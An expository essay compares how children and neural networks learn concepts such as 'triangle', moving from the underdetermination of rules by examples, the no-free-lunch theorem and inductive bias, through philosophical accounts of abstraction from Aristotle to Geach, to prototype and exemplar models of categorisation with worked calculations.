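# Human concept abstraction and statistical generalisation in machine learning

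## Learning a general idea from particular cases

Concept learning is forming a general idea from particular instances of a kind, so that the idea also covers instances not yet met. Psychologists study it in people and other animals, and computer scientists write programs that do something comparable. Philosophers have argued for much longer about how it is possible. The most widely used AI programs now learn from examples, so the comparison with human learning is relevant to what people can expect of those programs in new situations.

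A four-year-old who hears the word "triangle" applied to a wooden block, a road sign and a few drawings in a picture book soon applies it herself to a piece of toast cut corner to corner. A neural network learns the word differently. It is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as the brightness of each dot in an image, into an output, such as a label. A training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, changes those numbers a little at a time until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and produces sentences by repeating that step. Many recent language models also accept images.

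It is too simple to say that the child understands what makes something a triangle while the network has only fitted a mapping from inputs to labels. A child can use the word correctly some time before she has anything like the definition, or knows that three straight sides that close up make a triangle whatever their colour and size. *Promoting Mathematics Learning in Young Children Through the Use of Embodied Mathematics Teaching Modules* describes young children who recognised and sorted shapes reliably but were still unsure of untypical ones and of how sides relate to angles. About half of them could put four small triangles together into a larger one. The network's mapping works on whatever resembles its examples, but that mapping could still be the rule about three sides.

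### The basic terms

Scholars disagree about what a concept is. Otsuka (2026), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts the theories into four families, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance. A neutral working definition is that a concept is a representation, in a mind or a computer, used to sort things into a kind and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept "triangle" can pick out triangles and expect a new one to have three corners.

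Abstraction means forming a general representation from particular cases. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes it as extracting the structure that stays the same across instances while discarding incidental detail. The hard part is working out which details are incidental, because the examples are not labelled with this information. Generalisation means applying what one learned from some cases to new ones.

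A system's training distribution is the source of its examples, together with how often that source supplies each kind. If the source is a stack of school textbooks, most of the triangles will have roughly equal sides and rest on a flat base. An out-of-distribution case is one of a kind that the source rarely or never supplies, such as a long, thin triangle balanced on its sharpest corner. Kinds of examples can be more or less rare, so there is no sharp boundary between cases inside the distribution and cases outside it.

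### Why examples leave the rule open

Suppose a learner sees three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and has to predict y when x is 3. The obvious rule is y = x, which gives 3. But the rule

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

fits the same points exactly. At x = 0, 1 or 2 one of the factors in the added term is zero, so the term vanishes. At x = 3 it equals 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the prediction is 9.

Multiplying the added term by any constant c gives a rule that still passes through all three points but predicts 3 + 6c at x = 3. Setting c to 97/6, for example, makes the prediction 100. A fourth point at (3, 3) would eliminate every member of this family except the straight line, but a new family, with a further factor of (x − 3) in the added term, would fit all four points. The same method works for any finite number of points.

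Almost everyone still answers 3, and if pressed they will say that the straight line is simpler. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why that answer is problematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes his example, which concerns emeralds. Fix some future time t. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that gemologists have examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

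Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not, since which definition needs the date depends on which words a speaker treats as basic. He introduced a partner term, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of "green" would mention the date. The form of the words therefore gives no ground for preferring either vocabulary. Similarly, in a notation whose basic operation was the cubic, the straight line would need the more complicated formula.

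Goodman's solution was that "green" takes precedence because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in a great many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". That is a believable account of how people choose, but it does not show that the choice will turn out well, and he did not offer it as a guarantee. For the comparison with machines, it matters that his answer bases the preference on the learner's language and history rather than on the emeralds.

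### The no-free-lunch theorem

Computer science has its own version of the problem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), going only by the days before. There are eight possible histories. Let one learner always predict a repeat of yesterday and another always predict the reverse, and let both guess "tasty" on the first morning. Their wrong guesses, out of three, come out like this:

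| What happens | Predicts a repeat | Predicts the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each column adds up to 12 wrong guesses out of 24. Each learner has one history with no mistakes, three with one mistake, three with two, and one in which every guess is wrong. This holds for all 128 possible learners in this setting, including one that ignores the data and always predicts T.

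Sorting works the same way. Suppose each bowl is described by three yes-or-no features, so that there are eight possible bowls, and the learner tastes six of them. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right about both bowls in one of these cases, about one bowl in two of them, and about neither in the last. Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing whichever method does best on it. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) concludes that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that does worst is just as good.

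The theorem counts only cases outside the training data and needs a suitable measure of error, such as the number of wrong answers. Its most important assumption is that every possible way of labelling the unseen cases has the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this uniform weighting as unmotivated, and they cite Rao and colleagues, who called it the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. Under this weighting, each unseen bowl is a coin toss whatever one has tasted so far, so all learners perform equally well on average.

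Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he never claimed real problems are uniformly distributed. He uses the uniform weighting as a tool for proving things about other weightings. He argues that how well a learner does depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and that observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which learner to use. He is right about this last point. His critics can accept it and still keep a weaker result, which needs no uniform weighting, that for any rule that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well.

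*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is reason to expect alignment in practice. It measures the complexity of data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Nearly all the datasets in Wolpert's uniform average are close to incompressible, whereas real ones compress well. The paper's evidence suggests that neural networks also favour compressible data. The team rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, fed them to networks built for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would do better than chance on new rows. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and so did untrained models of the same design with random settings.

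A preference for simple rules explains much of why machine learning works, but it does not explain how a learner would recognise a thin triangle standing on its point. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems they discuss from failures on out-of-distribution cases. A preference for simplicity also does not single out the intended rule, because "has a flat base and a point at the top" is simple too and fits most of the triangles in a textbook.

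### Inductive bias, in machines and in people

Inductive bias breaks these ties. The term covers anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well, and it does not imply prejudice. Gordon and DesJardins widen Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition and distinguish representational bias, which concerns the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches among them. In the example of the three points, a program that can only draw straight lines will never predict 9. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that in many standard methods a person supplies this restriction openly, by choosing the set of candidate rules before the program sees any data.

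People are in the same position, as the examples of the points and the emeralds show. Somebody who answers "3" or "green" has gone beyond what she saw, and something in her determined how she generalised. The theorem is not the best way to show this because it covers fixed formal procedures, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that everyday human reasoning may not be one.

Experiments can detect some of these biases. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people and baboons six four-sided figures, one of which had a corner out of place, and asked for the odd one out. Adults did better when the other five were regular shapes such as squares than when they were lopsided. The baboons did about equally well with all the shapes. *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking* repeated the task with schoolchildren. Kindergarteners had error rates below 47% with squares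 and rectangles and between 64% and 75% with less regular figures, compared with 83% for guessing. Almost all of the children's advantage came from squares and rectangles, while adults' performance also varied with regularity among the less regular shapes. People therefore have a bias towards geometric regularity, which seems to change with age or schooling.

Every learner needs a bias to generalise beyond its examples, so we can't fault neural networks for having one or give people special credit for generalising. The debate should be about which biases people and networks have, and how well those biases suit the cases that matter.

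### Process, product and behaviour

The claim that people and networks learn differently may concern the process by which they learn from examples, the rule or concept they end up with, or their behaviour on new cases. People and networks can differ in one of these respects without differing in the others, but writers often assume that a strange process must produce a strange concept, or that a correct answer must come from the right concept.

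Different learning processes can produce the same rule. A person looks at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), notices that the two numbers in each pair match, and writes down y = x. A program given the same points starts from y = ax with a set to 0, measures its error, and adjusts a in small steps until it reaches 1. Both now have the same rule, so they will give the same answer at x = 1,000.

Learners can also acquire different things and still behave the same way, at least on the cases tested. *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) asked models that take both images and text to count the sides of shapes. On irregular polygons, most of the correct answers came from triangles, and accuracy on figures with four to eight sides was close to zero. In a related test, on shapes made by joining two regular polygons, most of the openly available models tended to give the same number whatever the picture showed. A model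 that always answers "three" will be right about every triangle without counting any sides. Human data can be just as ambiguous. Researchers have tried to predict which shapes people find hard using two models, a neural network for images and a symbolic model. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* reports that the two predict behaviour equally well in preschoolers but not in adults. We therefore can't tell from the children's answers alone which model is closer to what is in their heads.

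A model can also perform poorly on a task when it has mostly learned the concept involved. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on scenes full of shapes. When shown a single shape and asked whether it was, for instance, a parallelogram, the model was right 95.9% of the time. It counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of scenes, but counted the shapes of one class correctly in only 72.0%. Part of that drop may come from errors adding up. If the model misjudged each shape independently 4.1% of the time, it would judge every shape correctly in about 72% of scenes with eight shapes. How much this explains depends on how crowded the scenes were and whether the errors were independent. Either way, the low counting score is poor evidence that the model cannot recognise a parallelogram, because a model, like a person, can recognise the shape and still lose count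 in a crowded picture.

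## How philosophers explained abstraction

Philosophers asked how people get from particular triangles to the idea of a triangle long before psychologists ran experiments on the question. Most who appealed to abstraction agreed that the process starts with the senses, but they disagreed about what the mind does next. Each account is specific enough to treat as a procedure with an input, steps and an output, so one can look for the step at which it fails.

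### From perception to the universal

Aristotle came to abstraction in *Posterior Analytics* by asking how people know the first premises of proofs, since those premises cannot come from other proofs. If people had this knowledge from birth, Salmieri explains in *Advent of Universals in Posterior Analytics II 19*, they would possess something more exact than any proof without noticing it. If they acquire it, they must build it from something they already know, because Aristotle held that all learning works that way. He answered that people begin with a simpler ability, sense perception, which they share with every animal.

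According to Aristotle, when some animals perceive something, the impression remains after the thing has gone, and this is memory. Many memories of the same thing form a single experience, and from experience comes the universal, which is what is the same in all the instances. Aristotle compares this to an army in flight, where one soldier stops and stands his ground, then another, until the formation is restored. In the same way, a perceived individual "makes a stand" in the soul as a man, not as the particular man Callias. The process then repeats at a higher level, from kinds of animal to animal in general.

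A scientist's final goal is a definition, and an Aristotelian definition has two parts. The genus is the wider kind, and the differentia is what distinguishes the narrower kind within it. A triangle is a plane figure (genus) with three straight sides (differentia), and a human being is a rational animal. The tradition contrasted such definitions with ones that merely pick out the right things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* gives the stock example, "featherless biped". As long as people are the only featherless bipeds around, this definition picks out the same things as "rational animal". In an ancient story, Diogenes the Cynic plucks a chicken and carries it into Plato's lecture room. The chicken works like an out-of-distribution test in machine learning, because it is a new case that fits "featherless biped" but is not human.

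Bronstein (2012) doubts that Aristotle meant perception and memory to deliver full definitions. On his reading they supply preliminary accounts, which a separate inquiry turns into definitions. But even a preliminary account requires the step from many memories to one experience, which Aristotle does not explain. Whatever groups memories of Callias with memories of a stranger, and separates them from memories of a horse, must already treat people as alike. Aristotle says only that the soul "is so constituted as to be capable of this process." Lesher (2011), in *A Note on the Simile of the Rout in the Posterior Analytics*, takes the army simile to show that the soul can retain and organise many impressions, which describes the ability but not how it works. Salmieri, who calls the chapter "compressed and metaphorical", replies that Aristotle only meant to show how exact knowledge could arise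 from perception, and that he treated the psychology in another work, *De Anima*. That seems a fair defence of the chapter, though it does not explain how memories become experience.

### Aquinas and the active intellect

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), who joined Aristotle's philosophy to Christian theology, assigned the missing step to a special power, the active intellect (also "agent intellect"). His account is in *Question 85. The mode and order of understanding* of the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's edition). The active intellect works on a phantasm, his word for the image of a particular thing that the senses and imagination produce. A phantasm of Callias shows one man, with his own height and colouring. The active intellect turns towards this image and produces a likeness in a second power, the passive intellect. The likeness represents only human nature, without whatever makes Callias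 this individual. Aquinas warns against imagining that something travels from the image to the intellect, as a body moves from one place to another. The passive intellect then forms a definition, which a word expresses.

Aquinas considers the objection that abstraction must produce falsehoods, since no human nature exists apart from particular people. He replies that someone who says an apple's colour exists apart from the apple is wrong, but someone who thinks about the colour and ignores the apple makes no mistake. He thinks Plato confused the two, and so supposed that whatever people can consider separately must exist separately.

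For Aquinas, how much the intellect ignores depends on the subject. To think of human beings in general, it ignores each individual's particular flesh and bones but keeps the idea of flesh and bones, which is part of being human. To think of triangles, it also ignores what they are made of, such as wood or ink. Aquinas also holds that general ideas come before specific ones. A person sees a distant shape first as a body, then as an animal, then as a man, and only then as Socrates. Similarly, as Aristotle had remarked, small children begin by calling all men "father".

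The examples of flesh and ink show a gap in the procedure. The active intellect has to know that material matters in one case and not in the other, but it could learn this only from the nature it has yet to extract. Gordon, in *Reconstructing Aquinas's Process of Abstraction*, concedes that Aquinas explains what abstraction should do but usually not how it does it. He reports that recent scholars still call the doctrine "a kind of magic", and that Peter King finds it unable to meet the conditions that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set for turning a physical event into a mental symbol. Pasnau, in *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas*, explains the gap by noting that Aquinas inferred abstraction from his other beliefs rather than observing it in his own mind. Aquinas believed that the intellect grasps universal natures and that such natures do not exist by themselves, so he concluded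 that some process must extract them from particulars.

Gordon tries to supply a mechanism for abstraction. He suggests that before the intellect acts, the inner senses compare and correct what the outer senses deliver, so that a pole that looks broken in water appears straight. The individual detail then falls away gradually. He claims only that such a process could do what Aquinas requires, not that Aquinas had it in mind.

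### Locke's subtraction

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke explained abstraction without an active intellect. He thought the mind forms general ideas only by leaving things out, without adding anything. A child starts with ideas of her nurse and her mother, and uses "Nurse" and "Mamma" only for those two people. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities. She forms a new idea by dropping what is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary and Jane and keeping what they share, and she names it "man". Dropping the human shape and some other properties, while keeping body, life, sense and self-movement, gives "animal". Dropping sense and self-movement as well gives "living thing".

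Locke's account, in which the learner forms a general idea by leaving out whatever differs between examples, is clearer than anything in Aquinas, and so are its difficulties. Suppose a learner compares three triangles, with sides of 3, 4 and 5, of 6, 6 and 6, and of 5, 5 and 8. Leaving out everything in which they differ removes the lengths, angles and areas. The learner wants to be left with "three straight sides", but a side must have some length. Locke saw the difficulty with triangles. In a passage that Buckner quotes in *Empiricism without Magic*, he says that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other variety, but "all and none of these at once". He calls it something imperfect that cannot exist, in which the mind puts together parts of inconsistent ideas. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley made fun of this, asking whether two children really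 could not chat about their sugar-plums until they had tacked together numberless inconsistencies.

If a general idea is a kind of picture, Berkeley is right, because nobody can picture a triangle that is both equilateral and scalene. The contradiction disappears if the idea is more like a form with blanks: three straight sides, each of some length. But the learner can't get these blanks just by keeping what the triangles share and removing what differs. To write "length: ___", she must also have noticed that 3, 5 and 8 are values of a single quantity.

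Locke's own example of the sun raises another difficulty. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a later chapter of the *Essay*, Locke points out that the idea of the sun is general even though there is only one sun, since other things might fit the idea if they existed. A learner with only one instance has nothing to compare it with, and so cannot apply the rule "keep what they share". The learner must decide in some other way that the sun's heat and brightness belong to the idea and that its position at noon does not.

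Locke did not believe that general ideas formed in this way capture the natures of things. He distinguished two meanings of "essence". The nominal essence of a kind is the abstract idea that people attach to its name, which determines what the name applies to. The real essence is the inner constitution that causes a thing's observable qualities. The two are the same for a triangle, because a space enclosed by three lines is both what the word means and what all the properties of triangles follow from. They differ for the gold in a ring, which people call gold because it is yellow, heavy and fusible, although these qualities depend on an arrangement of tiny parts of which Locke said he had no idea.

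The Aristotelians of Locke's day held that a thing's substantial form both explained its properties and determined its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments Locke gave for separating these two roles. He argued that if nature cast every animal of a species in the same mould, there would be no malformed births or borderline cases. He also observed that natural things resemble one another in so many ways that people must choose which resemblances count. His opponents had replies to both arguments. A form can fail to shape unsuitable matter properly, as a ship's design fails when the ship is built of stone, and real forms may explain why some resemblances strike people as more important than others. *The Univocity of Real Essence in Locke* attributes a weaker claim to him, arguing that he accepts that there are real essences that would sort things correctly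 and denies only that our species words already follow them.

On either reading, comparing instances can reveal the essence of a triangle but not that of gold. Chemists eventually found gold's inner constitution, the 79 protons in each nucleus, but not by looking at many gold rings and ignoring their differences. Psychologists have since studied whether ordinary people nonetheless believe in such hidden natures.

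### One triangle standing for all

Berkeley and, after him, the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to do without abstract ideas. They held that all ideas are of particulars, and that a particular idea becomes general when someone uses it to stand for others of its sort.

Berkeley's example, from 1710, is the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Suppose a geometer thinks of a triangle with a right angle and two equal sides. She draws a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angles between this line and the two sides equal the two angles at the base, and together with the angle at the top they make up a straight line. No step uses the right angle or the equal sides, so the proof holds for every triangle, although she thought about only one. A proof of Pythagoras's theorem does use the right angle, so its conclusion holds only for right-angled triangles.

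Berkeley's account describes well how people reason with diagrams, and it doesn't require them to form an impossible picture. But the geometer has to be able to tell which features of her triangle the proof has used. In the 1734 edition, Berkeley added that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. This is very close to what Aquinas said about the apple, and it allows a kind of abstraction after all.

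In 1739, Hume gave more attention to the instances that the thinker does not have in mind. He says that when people have used the word "triangle" for many figures, hearing it brings one of them to mind and makes the others easy to recall. If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and claims that all three angles of a triangle are equal, she will at once think of scalene and isosceles triangles and see that she is wrong.

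Habit explains why some triangle comes to mind, but not why the useful one does, out of everything a person has seen. Hume admitted this, calling the power that collects the right ideas a kind of magical faculty, most perfect in great geniuses, that human understanding could not explain. Buckner objects that Berkeley and Hume have only moved the mystery from forming general ideas to choosing examples. He adds that an exact definition does not guarantee a wide enough choice of examples. For centuries people took Euclid's principles about parallel lines to be necessary truths, until nineteenth-century mathematicians, including Bernhard Riemann, described consistent geometries that break them.

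### The charge of circularity

These accounts share a recurring difficulty, and two twentieth-century philosophers argued that it is a flaw in the whole approach. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, examined Locke, Berkeley and Hume in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01). He argued that attending to the redness of an apple gives a person only that apple's redness, which is as particular as the apple itself. Taking it as an instance of red in general is a further act, which attention does not explain. Resemblance does not explain it either, because two things are always alike in some respect, such as colour or shape, and anyone who groups them by that respect is already treating it as one thing that both have.

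The British philosopher Peter Geach made a similar attack in *Mental Acts* (1957). He called his target "abstractionism", the doctrine that people acquire a concept by attending to one feature in experience and ignoring the others. Geach objected that people can pick out the relevant feature only if they can already sort things by it, and that this ability is the concept. Some of his examples are even harder for abstractionism to explain. A red thing's being coloured is not a separate feature from its redness, so no one can attend to it while ignoring the redness. And there is nothing in experience to attend to for "not" or "or". Geach concluded that the mind makes concepts rather than finding them. He admired Aquinas and did not consider him an abstractionist.

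The charge of circularity shows that attention and subtraction are not enough by themselves, but it leaves open whether people can learn concepts from instances. A baby can react differently to red things and green things before she has anything worth calling the concept "red", so some sensitivity to a feature can come first and the concept can grow out of it. The learner avoids the circle by having an inductive bias, which makes some features stand out but is not yet a concept. Buckner, who defends the empiricists, accepts this. He says that a mind with no built-in resources for perception, memory or attention would learn nothing from any amount of experience, and that the dispute now is whether those resources are general or specific to particular subjects.

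### The Thomist argument about machines

Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, instead conclude from the failure to find a mechanism that there cannot be a physical one. Their argument starts from Aquinas's principle, stated in the selections printed in *Background to Modern Philosophy*, that whatever a thing receives, it receives in its own manner. Wax receives the shape of a ring in one place and at one size. Any triangle that exists in matter, whether on paper or as a pattern in a brain, also has a particular size and angles. But a person who thinks of triangles as such has something in mind that applies equally to them all. Thomists conclude that whatever receives that thought is not material, and that a computer cannot have such a thought because it does all its work in matter.

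Gyula Klima, a specialist in medieval philosophy, says that if Aquinas's main thesis is right, the information in a machine gets its universality only from human concepts. The American philosopher Edward Feser defends the argument outright. Following James Ross, he adds that no physical fact about a calculator determines whether it is adding or following another rule that differs from addition only for numbers it will never reach. The three points that fit both a straight line and a cubic raise a similar problem about data. Feser thinks that a person who adds is definitely adding, and is therefore doing something that no physical process does.

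Naturalists, who hold that minds belong to the physical world, can answer the first version with a distinction from Aquinas himself. Pasnau, who is interpreting Aquinas and not arguing for naturalism, explains that for Aquinas being abstract is a way of representing things, not a way of existing. The thought of a triangle exists concretely, as a form in one person's intellect, and only its content is general. If a particular item in an intellect can represent every triangle, then being particular doesn't prevent it from representing something general, and it is unclear why being material would. For example, the printed word "triangle" is black and about a centimetre long, but it applies to triangles of every colour and size.

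Thomists reply that the printed word means something only because people understand it, which is Klima's point about borrowed meaning. The naturalist then has to explain how a physical state could represent a kind without anybody interpreting it. The usual proposals appeal to what normally causes the state, or to the function that evolution or learning has given it, and philosophers do not agree that any of them succeeds. A naturalist can reply to the calculator example that a brain is finite too, and that our confidence that we are definitely adding may go beyond what we know about ourselves. Feser answers that anyone who gives up that confidence can no longer claim to have reasoned validly about anything.

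The generality of thought does not by itself rule out a thinking machine. The argument also needs the premise that nothing physical can mean anything by itself, which is the point in dispute. Even if the premise is true, it tells us little about behaviour. A machine that sorted every triangle correctly would not refute the argument, which concerns what the machine has acquired, not how well it performs. Some Thomists have treated predication, as in "this shape is a triangle", as the clearest outward sign that a speaker grasps universals. Language models now produce such sentences, so a Thomist who denies that they grasp universals can no longer rely on that sign.

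### There and back

Buckner draws two problems from this history that any mechanism for abstraction has to solve, in a brain or in a computer. The first, which he takes from Locke's triangle, is that a learner must form a single representation from instances whose properties exclude one another. No triangle is both equilateral and scalene, for example, but the representation must cover both kinds.

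According to Berkeley and Hume, someone who has a general idea must also be able to work in the opposite direction and produce suitable instances from it. Suppose a student wonders whether a line dropped straight down from the top corner of a triangle always lands on its base. If she pictures only triangles whose top corner is above the base, she will say yes. She needs to think of one that leans so far over that its top corner is beyond the end of the base. She may never have seen such a triangle, so she can't rely on remembering one, and varying the triangles she pictures at random could take a long time. She has to know that the angles of a triangle can vary, and how far they can go before the figure stops being a triangle.

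She would need the same knowledge to recognise the leaning triangle if someone else drew it. Buckner therefore regards the two problems as aspects of the same problem, and argues that a family of neural networks designed for images shows how a physical system can solve both aspects.

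## Sorting things by similarity

Aristotle and Aquinas expected abstraction to end in a definition, and for much of the twentieth century many psychologists and linguists assumed that ordinary concepts are definitions too. On this definitional theory, a concept is a set of individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, so a thing belongs to the category exactly when it meets all of them. "Triangle" fits the theory well. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) point out that if every member of a category meets the same conditions, every member should be an equally good example of it, which psychologists can test.

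In most early experiments, psychologists assumed the theory was true. They made up categories with an exact rule, such as red cards in one pile and green cards in the other, and studied how people discovered the rule. These experiments show how people learn categories that have definitions, but not whether "bird" or "furniture" has one.

### Games, furniture and bookends

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that many everyday words have no definition of this sort. He told his readers to look at actual games and see whether they all have something in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall does not. Tennis takes skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein compared the overlapping similarities among games to the resemblances among family members. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family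 Resemblances*, write the pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each item shares an element with another but no element is common to all of them.

People who believe in definitions can always reply that nobody has looked hard enough for the common element, so Rosch and Mervis asked ordinary people what they know about the members of a category. They chose 20 items from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Two judges removed plainly false answers and filled in obvious omissions. Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes could not define their categories because they also applied to many things outside them, as being edible applies to bread as well as fruit.

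Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely the rest of its category shared its attributes. The scores correlated strongly with how good an example people had judged the item to be. Chairs came at the top of the ratings for furniture and telephones at the bottom. Natural categories could provide only correlational evidence, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings, in which they could control how many letters the strings shared. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people identified them faster and rated them more typical.

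People are inconsistent about what belongs at the edges of a category. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but on intermediate cases such as bookends they disagreed with each other, and often with their own answers from the other session.

Some of these findings are weaker evidence against definitions than others. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis pointed out in 1999 that people who call a robin a better example of a bird than an ostrich still say, if asked, that a thing either is a bird or isn't. Likewise, a triangle resting on a flat base is more typical than a thin one standing on its point, but both are triangles. Typicality could reflect how people recognise members quickly, while something else determines membership. The bookends are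 harder to reconcile with definitions, since someone with a precise definition of furniture should give the same answer about them twice. Rosch herself warned that her principles of categorisation describe how categories form in a culture and are not a model of how anyone's mind sorts things, so psychologists still had to supply one.

### The pattern nobody had seen

The American psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele published an influential experiment on this in 1968, using patterns of dots. In the standard version of the task, the experimenter creates a prototype by scattering nine dots at random over the middle of a grid, then makes any number of distortions of it by shifting each dot a little according to a statistical rule. Participants learn to sort the distortions of several prototypes into separate categories without seeing the prototypes. Afterwards they classify a mixture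 of old distortions, new distortions and the prototypes.

According to Medin and Schaffer's summary of this and similar later experiments, people classified the unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on, but did worse on other new patterns. When several days passed between training and test, they forgot more about the trained patterns than about the prototypes.

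The natural explanation is that people had worked out the average of each category, though their behaviour doesn't prove it, since they could have classified the prototype correctly without ever having formed one. On this account, they remembered both the particular patterns and a summary of them, and forgot the particulars faster. This sounds very like the abstraction that Locke was looking for, and it needs no definition.

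### Prototype models

A prototype model represents each category by a summary of its typical features, and assigns a new item to the category whose summary is closest. The psychologist Stephen Reed gave the idea an exact form in 1972. For a feature such as size, the prototype has the average value. For colour it has the commonest value, because people who have seen red and blue examples do not behave as if they had seen purple ones. The distance between an item x and a prototype p is then a weighted sum over the features:

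distance = w₁|x₁ − p₁| + w₂|x₂ − p₂| + …

Each weight w expresses how much attention the person pays to that feature.

The model accounts directly for typicality and for Posner and Keele's result, and it needs little memory. But an average loses information. Suppose a category contains small red things and large blue things, but no small blue ones. A prototype that records size and colour separately cannot represent this link between them.

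Prototypes are also hard to combine. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so averaging those two prototypes would not identify it. James Hampton proposed that people pool the features of both concepts, remove those that conflict, such as being cuddly, and then add what they know about actual pet fish. This description seems right, though the last two steps depend on knowledge that is not in either prototype.

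### Comparing with remembered instances

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people might classify things without using a summary of each category. In their context model, a person stores particular instances, called exemplars, and a new item brings similar exemplars to mind along with their categories. The probability that the person chooses a category is the new item's total similarity to that category's exemplars divided by its total similarity to all the exemplars in memory.

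The model multiplies similarities across features, whereas a prototype model adds distances. Two items score 1 on a feature if they match and between 0 and 1 if they differ. A shop mannequin matches a human being in shape, size and clothing, but people don't classify it as human. Multiplication captures this because a score near zero for being alive makes the whole product close to zero. Under addition, the matches in shape and clothing would still count heavily towards classifying the mannequin as human.

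The two kinds of model make different predictions in an example from Medin and Schaffer. Each item has four yes-or-no features, written as a string of ones and zeros. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The most common value of each feature gives 1111 as the prototype of A and 0000 as the prototype of B. A new item, 0101, differs from each prototype in two features, so a prototype model that weights the features equally predicts that people are equally likely to put it in either category.

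The context model instead predicts that people will favour A. The new item differs from one stored member of A, 0001, in one feature, and from every member of B in two. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the item's similarities to A's members are 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, which add up to 0.417. Its similarity to each of B's three members is 0.09, which adds up to 0.27. A's share of the total is 0.417/0.687, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 61% of the time.

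One very close match therefore counts for more than several moderate ones. Medin and Schaffer designed four experiments around this difference, using geometric shapes and simple drawings of faces. Their model fitted the results consistently better than models that add up evidence from separate features, including prototype models.

### The generalized context model

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model in 1986 to features that vary continuously, such as size or brightness. *The generalized context model* (2012) illustrates the idea with birds: the model assumes that people represent the category by storing individual birds in memory, and classify a new object by its similarity to them. The distance between two items is a weighted sum, much as in Reed's model, although for some kinds of feature it is a straight-line distance instead. Similarity then falls exponentially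 with distance:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

Here e is about 2.718, and c is the person's sensitivity, or how sharply she tells things apart. When c is 1, each extra unit of distance reduces similarity to about 37% of what it was. Because e raised to a sum is the product of the separate powers, adding distances in this formula amounts to multiplying similarities, as Medin and Schaffer had done.

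If S_A is the item's summed similarity to the exemplars of A, and S_B its summed similarity to those of B, then in the basic version

probability of choosing A = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Suppose that c is 1 and that a new item lies at distances 1 and 2 from the two exemplars of A, and 2 and 3 from the two exemplars of B.

| Category | Distances | Similarities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.368 and 0.135 | 0.503 |
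| B | 2 and 3 | 0.135 and 0.050 | 0.185 |

The probability of choosing A is 0.503/0.688, or about 0.73. Raising c to 2 makes it about 0.88, and lowering c to 0.5 makes it about 0.62. At c = 0 all items are equally similar, and the probability is 0.5. The model therefore predicts that the probability changes smoothly as the item moves from A's exemplars towards B's, with no sudden switch at a boundary.

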